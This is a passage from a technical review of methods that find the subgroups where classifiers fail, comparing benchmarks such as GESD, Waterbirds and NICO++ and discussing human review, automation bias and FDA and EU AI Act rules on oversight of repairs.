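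These four give 26 correct examples out of 40, or 0.65. Over all 21 failures, the count is 153 out of 210, or 0.73.

The score of 0.9 for people in cars is misleading because being out of focus is unrelated to being in a car. An engineer who trusted the description would collect the wrong images. *GH-ESD* scored above zero on all 21 failures, but when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the descriptions themselves, it found a match for only 19.

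Precision at 10 also doesn't penalize false hypotheses. Only the best group counts, so a method can add a hundred useless groups without lowering its score, and one of them may match by luck. Suppose a true slice makes up 10% of the images and a method returns groups of random images. On average, a single group would score 0.10, and the best of 36, the number FACTS returns per class, would score 0.34. The best of 102, the length of *GH-ESD*'s list, would score 0.39, and the best of HiBug2's 3,666 would score 0.54. Real groups overlap and aren't random, so these figures don't show how much each method gained from the length of its list, but long lists have an advantage.

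A missed failure lowers the score only if it is on the benchmark's list. Even for listed failures, precision at 10 covers only ten examples, which may be a tiny part of the slice. Yenamandra and colleagues also took as many top-ranked images as each true slice contained and measured how much of the slice these images recovered. On NICO++ with a 95% link, FACTS had a precision at 10 of 0.62 but recovered only 34% of the average slice. Domino scored 0.27 and recovered 15%. Ten good examples may be enough to suggest a hypothesis, but they are a poor basis for labelling a whole training set.

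### Counting missed failures and false alarms

Plumb and colleagues replaced precision at 10 with two measures that need a complete list of failures. A returned group belongs to a true failure if at least 80% of its images do. The method has found a true failure if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. The discovery rate is the share of true failures found. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true failure.

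They tested four clustering methods on 100 synthetic setups, then planted failures in classifiers trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. One classifier detected animals but failed on zebras and on elephants pictured with people.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
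| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The discovery rates fell on photographs even though Plumb and colleagues had relaxed both 80% thresholds to 50%. The ranking changed too, with Domino overtaking Spotlight, partly because CLIP suits photographs better than drawings of squares. Planting failures was also less reliable, and the team excluded 25 of 90 set-ups because the classifier hadn't learned every intended failure. They couldn't calculate a false discovery rate for photographs, because a group that matched no planted failure might still be a real failure.

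The low false discovery rates on synthetic images make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Plumb and colleagues counted only as many of a method's top groups as it needed to reach its discovery rate, and left out the setups in which it found nothing.

All four methods found a smaller share of a classifier's failures when it had more of them, often because they merged two failures into one group. This helps explain why Domino scored 1.0 on Waterbirds, which has one true slice per class, but no more than 0.27 on NICO++, which has five. A method's score on a benchmark with one failure per class is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work on an ordinary classifier, which may have many.

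None of the four methods uses a language model to propose hypotheses. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) similarly tests a pipeline that states its hypotheses in words. On three of its benchmarks, 50% to 61% of the hypotheses that passed the pipeline's tests were correct under a strict matching rule, and 61% to 67% under a lenient one. In one run over five benchmarks, the pipeline found the planted shortcuts on two benchmarks under the strict rule and four under the lenient one. Background descriptions such as "forested" and "seaside" satisfied neither rule. Much of the measured success therefore depends on how the grader decides whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

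### Results on GESD

*GH-ESD* compared its method with three others on the 21 detection failures. HiBug2 appears twice because the researchers ran it with GPT-5.2 and again with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model they used for their own method.

| Method | Precision at 5 | Precision at 10 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
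| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| *GH-ESD* | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The comparison with FACTS is not very informative. FACTS works on whole images, so the researchers counted an image as an error if any detection in it was wrong. A photograph with one missed face and nine detected ones therefore counted the same as one where the detector missed every face. The comparison with HiBug2 is fairer because HiBug2 already supported object detection.

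HiBug2 with Gemini trails *GH-ESD* by 0.01 at five examples, 0.10 at ten and 0.14 at twenty, so the sentence hypotheses seem to stay accurate further down the ranking. However, *GH-ESD*'s scores for individual failures range from 0.2 to 1.0, and their average over 21 failures has a standard error of about 0.05, so the lead at ten could be considerably larger or smaller on a different set of failures.

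The difference is clearer when one grades the hypotheses instead of the examples.

| | *GH-ESD* | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slices returned | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share that match an expert-defined failure (precision) | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Share of expert-defined failures matched (recall) | 0.90 | 0.71 |

These figures imply about 27 unmatched slices for GH-ESD and about 2,350 for HiBug2, which did worse despite a looser matching rule. At one minute per slice, an engineer would need under two hours to review all of GH-ESD's slices and 61 hours to review all of HiBug2's.

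### How much the language model adds

LADDER is a good test of whether language-model reasoning finds more than clustering. Ghosh and colleagues reported that it had higher precision at 10 than Domino and FACTS, with a 50% improvement on medical images. *GH-ESD* collected figures suggesting that LADDER does not outperform them on photographs.

| Method | Proposes with a language model | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (75% / 90% / 95%) |
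|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | No | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.27 |
| FACTS | No | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.60 / 0.62 |
| LADDER | Yes | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 / 0.52 / 0.54 |
| *GH-ESD* | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.66 / 0.69 |

*GH-ESD* ran LADDER on NICO++ but copied the other rival results from earlier papers, which had trained their classifiers differently, so most of these numbers do not come from a new head-to-head test. Domino's perfect score on Waterbirds, for example, comes from Yenamandra and colleagues, but Ghosh and colleagues found Domino behind LADDER in their own runs. Results seem to depend as much on which laboratory ran the test as on the method. The differences on the easier benchmarks are also tiny. CelebA has only one true slice, so a single photograph makes the difference between a score of 0.9 and 1.0.

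On NICO++, which is more informative, FACTS beat LADDER at every strength without using a language model. FACTS first trains a classifier with a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it rely more heavily on the shortcut, and then clusters the images using CLIP vectors and the biased classifier's outputs. Without the CLIP vectors, it still scored 0.58 at the 95% setting, above LADDER's 0.54. Domino scored low partly because it works on an ordinary classifier. Yenamandra and colleagues also clustered with CLIP vectors and predicted labels, much as Domino does, but took the labels from the biased classifier, and this scored 0.38. A practical disadvantage of FACTS is that a failure of the deliberately biased classifier may not be a failure of the one that people will use.

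*GH-ESD* did run a new comparison of WGA after repair, averaging ten runs with different random seeds.

| Method | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| LADDER, original paper | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| LADDER, rerun | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Domino | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| FACTS | 88.9% | 60.0% |
| *GH-ESD* | 90.4% | 88.2% |

LADDER's results held up fairly well: the rerun scored 1.8 and 1.1 points lower, and the standard deviation between runs was about 1.5 points on each dataset. On Waterbirds, all four methods scored within 1.5 points of one another, so there is no sign that a language model helped. On CelebA, both methods that use a language model beat Domino by at least five points.

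Part of LADDER's lead on CelebA may come from its separate last layers. The other three methods shared a simpler repair, so the gap of 5.5 points between *GH-ESD* and Domino is better evidence that the slices themselves were more useful. Precision at 10 can also be a poor guide to performance after repair. FACTS had the same precision as Domino on CelebA, but its WGA after repair was almost 23 points lower, and slightly below the 62.2% that Ghosh and colleagues reported for an unrepaired classifier.

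The researchers who did the rerun were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to get the best out of LADDER. They did use LADDER's published classifiers, slices and training settings, which limits how unfair the comparison could be. The same caution applies to the original paper, whose authors ran Domino and FACTS themselves.

On familiar photographs, then, short, readable hypotheses are a stronger reason to use language-model reasoning than the number of failures it finds. LADDER reported its largest advantage on medical images, where a language model's knowledge of disease could plausibly matter more. *GH-ESD* did not rerun the medical-image experiments.

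### Why benchmark scores may be too high

A language model may have learned about known failures from its training text rather than from the images. Many papers explain, for example, that classifiers trained on Waterbirds rely on the background. Ghosh and colleagues kept dataset names out of LADDER's prompts, but captions full of seagulls, oceans and bamboo forests could still let a language model identify Waterbirds.

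Nobody seems to have measured how much training data contamination helps discovery pipelines. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found substantial overlap between training data and well-known text benchmarks such as MMLU, and larger Llama models generally gained more from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites evidence that methods for detecting contamination in a language model rarely agree, which makes them unreliable.

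GESD is newer, so memorised answers are less of a concern. But the hypotheses that *GH-ESD* drew from general knowledge alone scored almost as high on GESD as HiBug2 did, so a good score is weak evidence that a pipeline can discover a failure specific to one classifier.

Expert-defined slices also favour failures that are easy to put into words. A researcher reviewing errors can write down "closed umbrella", but may not notice a faint noise pattern from one brand of camera. Models have a similar tendency. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) asked VLMs to explain their answers on Waterbirds and CelebA. All of them often acknowledged relying on a bird's surroundings, but none acknowledged using gender to judge hair colour, although many mentioned the person's gender. The pipeline in *Peel, Don't Whack* also never named gender on CelebA, because its prompt ruled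 out hypotheses about the object's identity. LADDER's closest hypotheses to gender were a black jacket, a woman with long hair and a woman in a red dress.

Removing errors outside the expert-defined slices makes GESD easier in another way. The benchmark's only slice of missed people is people in cars, so every missed person left in the data belongs to it. A vague hypothesis about people can then pick out the right errors, which may be how "out-of-focus person" scored 0.9. Removing these errors can also make a good hypothesis look false. If a detector misses people carrying large boxes but the experts didn't list that failure, the benchmark no longer contains the evidence for it.

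The range of tasks is also narrow. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises the standard benchmarks for covering few correlations and for relying on groups that researchers know in advance. The best VLM scored only 37.9% on the paper's more varied questions. Pipelines that use VLMs to tag or match images may therefore have weaknesses that Waterbirds and CelebA don't expose.

### A better test

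A fairer test would use new correlations that no language model could have read about. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) shows how easily researchers can create a dataset for such a test. Its Citybirds dataset copies Waterbirds but replaces the land and water backgrounds with urban and rural scenes. If a pipeline did well on Waterbirds and badly on such a copy, the language model's memory of Waterbirds would be a likely explanation. Citybirds has been public since 2024, so a new test needs another pair of backgrounds, and its makers should keep the details private until the test is over.

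Researchers should plant several failures in each classifier, including some that are rare and some that are hard to describe, such as a slight colour cast. They must confirm that the classifier fails on each one. They should also include classifiers with no planted failure, to see how often a pipeline reports one anyway, and leave all natural errors in place. If a pipeline reports a failure that doesn't match any of the planted ones, the researchers should test for it on a fresh set of images. If the classifier does badly there too, the pipeline should get credit for finding a failure they didn't know about.

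Every method should examine the same classifiers and return at most, say, 20 hypotheses. Raters who don't know which method wrote each hypothesis would compare it with the planted failures, using a matching rule fixed in advance. The main results would be the discovery rate and the false discovery rate. To separate discovery from general knowledge, researchers would also ask a language model for 20 hypotheses from the task description alone, and report how many more failures each pipeline finds than the language model does alone.

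The test would need about 80 planted failures to distinguish a method that finds 60% of them from one that finds 80%, or somewhat fewer if both methods are tested on the same failures. Synthetic images and artificial dependencies, like those in the 130 models built to grade the SAIA agent, make it practical to plant that many. The test would still need a smaller set of real photographs, given how far discovery rates fell when Plumb and colleagues moved from drawings to COCO.

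## What people have to check and decide

Precision at 10 and similar scores measure the quality of the groups that a discovery method returns, but a person usually still has to look at each group, work out what its images have in common and decide whether to act on it. People often get this wrong, even when the group looks convincing.

### How well people read a group of errors

Johnson and colleagues tested this with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, with the classifier's errors marked, and wrote down where the classifier seemed to fail. Each group came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of misclassified images, and the students didn't know which. The team could test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the performance gap exceeded 20 points.

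| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct, and only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more planted failures than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, so a higher discovery rate doesn't guarantee that people will draw better conclusions.

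Hypotheses that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. The rank correlation between the number of fitting images and the performance gap was 0.08. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot.

A group of similar errors can mislead people about their cause. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of all train pictures, and also on 85% of 200 pictures of trains in snow. It still gets 30 of the snowy pictures wrong, so a program that searches for errors could fill a gallery of 20 with them. People who saw the gallery would probably blame the snow, even though the classifier is just as accurate on trains without it. A random sample of 20 snowy pictures would contain about three errors, the same as a random sample of 20 other train pictures.

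The students also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. They gave three different hypotheses for another 30%. That averages about two distinct hypotheses per group, and testing both usually takes little effort. A team should therefore collect its members' hypotheses separately before discussing them.

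Some students asked to see more images to check their answers, and Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people examples that contradict their hypothesis. A reviewer needs the result of the frozen test, a random sample of the images that fit the description (including those the classifier gets right), and some errors on images that don't fit it. Specialists may read images from their own field better than students read everyday photographs, but they need the same evidence.

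### Which decisions belong to people

Better evidence makes a reviewer's job easier, but some decisions depend on values or expert knowledge that the test data don't contain.

| Stage | What a person decides | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | What counts as an error | People who use the classifier or are affected by it |
| Matching and testing | Whether the labels and matches are right | Trained labellers, with experts for hard cases |
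| Before the repair | Whether a feature is a shortcut or real evidence | Experts in the field |
| Choosing a repair | Which losses are acceptable, and for whom | Whoever answers for the people affected |
| Release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A named person who has the power to refuse |

Defining an error is hardest when people disagree about the right answer. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) asked 24 people without technical training to find harmless political statements that a toxicity filter flagged. Half were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote statements both for their own side and on behalf of the other. Reviewers from the side being represented accepted the statements about half as often when the writer belonged to the other side. A team that wants to know which comments a filter wrongly blocks for some group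 should therefore ask members of that group.

If testers can only answer "pass" or "fail", a vague definition of failure can go unnoticed. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) added a "not sure" option. Three practitioners who tested a question-answering system used it for about 13% of the tests they saved, including a question about whether iPhones or Android phones are better. Others were unsure whether a sentence about a single mother working to support her children should count as positive. The team has to settle such cases before it measures an error rate, or the rate will partly reflect each labeller's guess about the rules.

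Medical classifiers need a different kind of judgement. Ghosh and colleagues have clinicians validate LADDER's findings before any repair, and its results for pneumothorax show why. The attributes it lists include chest tubes, which are a shortcut, but also loculated pneumothorax, which is a form of the disease. A clinician could remove that attribute in seconds. If it stayed, LADDER's repair, which balances the data on each attribute, would need X-rays of people who have a loculated pneumothorax but no pneumothorax. No such people exist, so any that the matcher found would be mistakes.

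Calcium deposits in mammograms are harder to judge because some patterns are signs of cancer. Ghosh and colleagues treat the deposits as a shortcut because the classifier does worse on cancers without them. The repair should help the classifier find cancers that lack calcium deposits without teaching it to ignore the deposits altogether. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that expert validation is subjective and want to standardise it. A first step would be to have two clinicians judge each attribute independently and record their reasons.

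### Putting a person in charge of the search

LADDER's experts see the hypotheses only after the search has finished. AdaVision, a tool described by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, lets a person steer it. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from a collection of five billion. The user marks a few of the model's answers as right, wrong or off-topic. For the next search, the program combines the topic's text vector, q_t, with q_i, a weighted average of up to three image vectors, preferably from failures:

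$$q = \frac{q_t \sin(\lambda\alpha) + q_i \sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}$$

α is the angle between the two vectors, and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. The results match the words when λ is close to 1 and resemble the earlier failures when it is close to 0. A small classifier trained on the user's marks ranks likely failures first, and GPT-3 suggests new topics.

Forty people tried AdaVision with and without these adaptive features, for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many failures with the features, and 12 of the 40 found at least two failure-prone topics, compared with only one person without the features. What counted as a failure depended on how the model would be used. A captioning model's mistake, for example, counted only if it would seriously mislead a visually impaired person.

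That experiment measured how much the program helps a person. Gao and colleagues tested the reverse by comparing AdaVision's topics with Domino's on six kinds of object, using new pictures that fitted each topic.

| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" and the object's name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two captioning methods | 7.3% to 8.6% | 20.4% to 25.5% |
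| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's users had searched only for failures of ViT-H/14, but their topics were also hard for ResNet-50. The table leaves out the Domino captions that were nonsensical or missed the object entirely, which made up 62% of captions with one captioning method and 33% with the other. Current VLMs would probably write fewer nonsensical captions. The comparison also favours AdaVision somewhat, because one of its developers searched for failures on two of the six objects and the team used the five topics with the most failures for each object.

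The team then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images from the AdaVision topics. Accuracy on new images of those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it to 82.5%, so just over half of the gain didn't depend on finding the failures. The team also tested 19 control topics where the repair might have made the model worse. For example, the model had often mistaken lemons beside a cup of tea for consommé, so they checked that it could still recognise consommé. Accuracy on the control topics was 91.3% before the repair and 91.9% after it.

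AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool, does the same for text. A language model suggests test sentences, and a person keeps the valid ones and sorts them into topics, which guide the next suggestions. With AdaTest, ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute as with CheckList, an earlier template-based tool. Twenty-four people without technical training found about ten times as many as when they wrote their own sentences. They always wrote their own sentences first, so practice may explain some of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

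A person also needs to keep testing after a repair. One sentiment classifier labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After fine-tuning on corrected examples, it labelled clearly negative ones, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban", as neutral. Another round of testing exposed the new error. In the controlled experiments, new failures became hard to find after about three or four rounds. Classifiers trained only on examples from the first round tended to get worse on other topics.

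Rastogi and colleagues' version of AdaTest lets people ask the language model for particular kinds of test. The model's suggestions produced 80% of the failures people found in a sentiment classifier and 64% of those they found in a question-answering system. People contributed the theories about what causes failures. For example, one expert saw the classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that good news in the first half of a sentence would often cause this error.

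### Stating the correction in words

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) requires even less from people. A user sees the images of one class that the classifier got right beside those it got wrong, and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it." CLIP divides the images by how well they match the phrase, and a score shows how well this split separates errors from correct answers. The user can then try another phrase. Finally, *Clarify* retrains the classifier's last layer with a method similar to GroupDRO, using the two parts of the class as the groups.

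In a study with 26 non-experts, people spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset.

| Method | Waterbirds, WGA / average | CelebA, WGA / average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.4% / 96.0% | 31.1% / 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 48.6% / 95.2% | 65.8% / 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean over participants | 69.8% / 84.1% | 83.7% / 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% / 90.7% | 88.8% / 92.9% |
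| GroupDRO, with group labels | 81.3% / 88.1% | 89.2% / 91.8% |

On CelebA, study participants who spent a few minutes on the task came within six points of a method that needs a group label for every training image. On Waterbirds, the typical participant gained 6 points of WGA but lost 12 points of average accuracy. The standard deviation across participants there was 9 points, so perhaps a quarter of them got a lower WGA than ordinary training does. These figures use each participant's best phrase, and choosing that phrase by WGA requires group labels, which a new project would lack.

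On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues used Clarify themselves and found 31 weak spots, such as sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. They also ran Bias-to-Text on several of the same classes, and for bighorn sheep it produced the keyword "goat", which is nearly the name of the class. The classifier was already 45.2% accurate on the weak spots Bias-to-Text found, and retraining on them lowered this to 44.3%. Lee and colleagues still recommend showing people such keywords as a starting point.

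Clarify can't help with a failure that people can't describe or that CLIP can't recognise, which rules out much of medical imaging. Some participants also wrote phrases that were too general, such as "birds" for a bird classifier.

### Where to spend a limited number of labels

When a phrase isn't enough to pick out a slice, people can label some examples and let a program label the rest. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied how to choose those examples with online comments from a toxicity dataset. A small classifier predicts whether each comment belongs to a slice, and a person labels the comment it is least sure about:

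$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\; \max\big(P(\text{in the slice} \mid x),\; P(\text{not in the slice} \mid x)\big)$$

The classifier then learns from the answer and chooses another example. Such methods needed fewer labels than random selection or methods that selected varied examples, and they reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. After 250 of the 12,504 available labels, one classifier was 85.8% accurate at identifying comments that readers had marked "disagree".

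Slices defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels because the comments share obvious words. With a simpler classifier, accuracy on some slices defined by readers' reactions, including "disagree" and "sad", hardly improved over the first thousand labels. Accuracy can also overstate how well the method works, because if 80% of the comments were outside a slice, always answering "no" would score 80%. Since the slices were known in advance, the experiment shows how few labels a person must provide before the method can extend them to other comments, but it doesn't test whether the method can find a new failure.

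A team shouldn't use labels chosen in this way to estimate an error rate, because the program selects borderline cases. A team that can collect 400 labels might use 250 to train the program to recognise the slice and keep 150 for random samples, to audit the matcher and correct the estimated performance gap. Specialists' time is the scarcest resource, so trained labellers can mark visible chest tubes while radiologists look for faint signs of a collapsed lung.

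### Choosing between groups

The invented pneumothorax repair used to illustrate the release checks caught 11 more untreated patients per 1,000 X-rays, but it missed four more treated patients and raised ten more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. Count a missed untreated patient as 1 unit of harm, a missed treated patient as a, and a false alarm as c. The repair reduces total harm if

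$$11 > 4a + 10c$$

If a is 0.2, the repair is worthwhile as long as a false alarm does less harm than a missed untreated patient. Even if a is 1, it is worthwhile when c is below 0.7.

Whether the repair is worthwhile can change outside the test set, where 20% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. If only 5% of a hospital's X-rays show one and the error rates stay the same, the repaired classifier catches about 2.75 more untreated patients per 1,000 X-rays, misses one more treated patient and raises about 12 more false alarms. With a at 0.2, c now has to be below about 0.21 for the repair to be worthwhile. A department where each false alarm means an urgent CT scan might reasonably refuse a repair that another department would accept. Whoever sets a and c should do so before seeing the confirmation results, using the numbers they expect in their own hospital.

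### Whether to leave people out

There are good reasons to automate more of the work. The students in Johnson and colleagues' study were right only about half the time, whereas the result of a statistical test fixed in advance doesn't depend on how coherent a gallery of examples looks. People can't carefully inspect thousands of slices, and experts can bring their own biases into the search.

However, a test is only as good as the definitions and labels it relies on. Liu and colleagues warn that language models or agents that inspect errors can produce fluent conclusions without valid statistical support. EvalRx's frozen tests address that problem, but they can't determine whether a label is wrong, whether calcium is a sign of cancer or how much a false alarm matters.

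A human check adds little if the reviewer just agrees with the machine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The study tested diagnosis rather than the review of failure hypotheses, but a clinician who reviews a list of confidently stated "biases" is in a similar position.

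A team can measure this deference by adding some hypotheses it knows to be false to the review list. Suppose half of a pipeline's hypotheses are true and a reviewer approves 95% of the true ones. If the reviewer also approves 80% of the false ones, an approved hypothesis has a 54% chance of being true, barely above the 50% before review. If the reviewer approves only 20% of the false ones, the chance is 83%. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's should help reduce the deference.

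Approval is most useful for the changes that could do the most harm. EvalRx requires it for any repair that changes a model's weights. Its ChartQA repair left the weights unchanged, so it would not need approval under this rule, even though it changed whether 51 of 128 answers were right. A new last layer that changed three answers would need it. The rule would be safer if it also considered the number of changed answers and the possible harm. EvalRx keeps a detailed record of the data splits, hypotheses, test verdicts and repair attempts, so whoever approves a repair can check how the system arrived at it.

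### What regulators require

In the United States, change control plans let the FDA do part of the approval before a repair exists. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the final guidance covers all three main routes to market and sets out when a change still needs a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that guidance documents don't create legally enforceable duties. But a manufacturer without an authorised plan may have to file a new application for a change that a plan would have covered.

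Approval in advance is hard to apply to automated discovery because nobody can list failures that a pipeline hasn't found yet. A manufacturer could instead describe a type of repair, such as retraining the last layer on balanced data, with fixed limits on harm to each patient group. The plan might then cover repairs for newly found slices, but not a repair that changed the device's intended use. The rules for newer kinds of model are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

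The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of relying on the output automatically. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

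The oversight duty doesn't require a person to approve every repair, but slice results are useful for oversight because a radiologist can't compensate for a weakness that nobody has disclosed. The Act also requires instructions that describe a system's known limits and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people. If a classifier still misses many collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube, the instructions should state this and give the measured miss rate.
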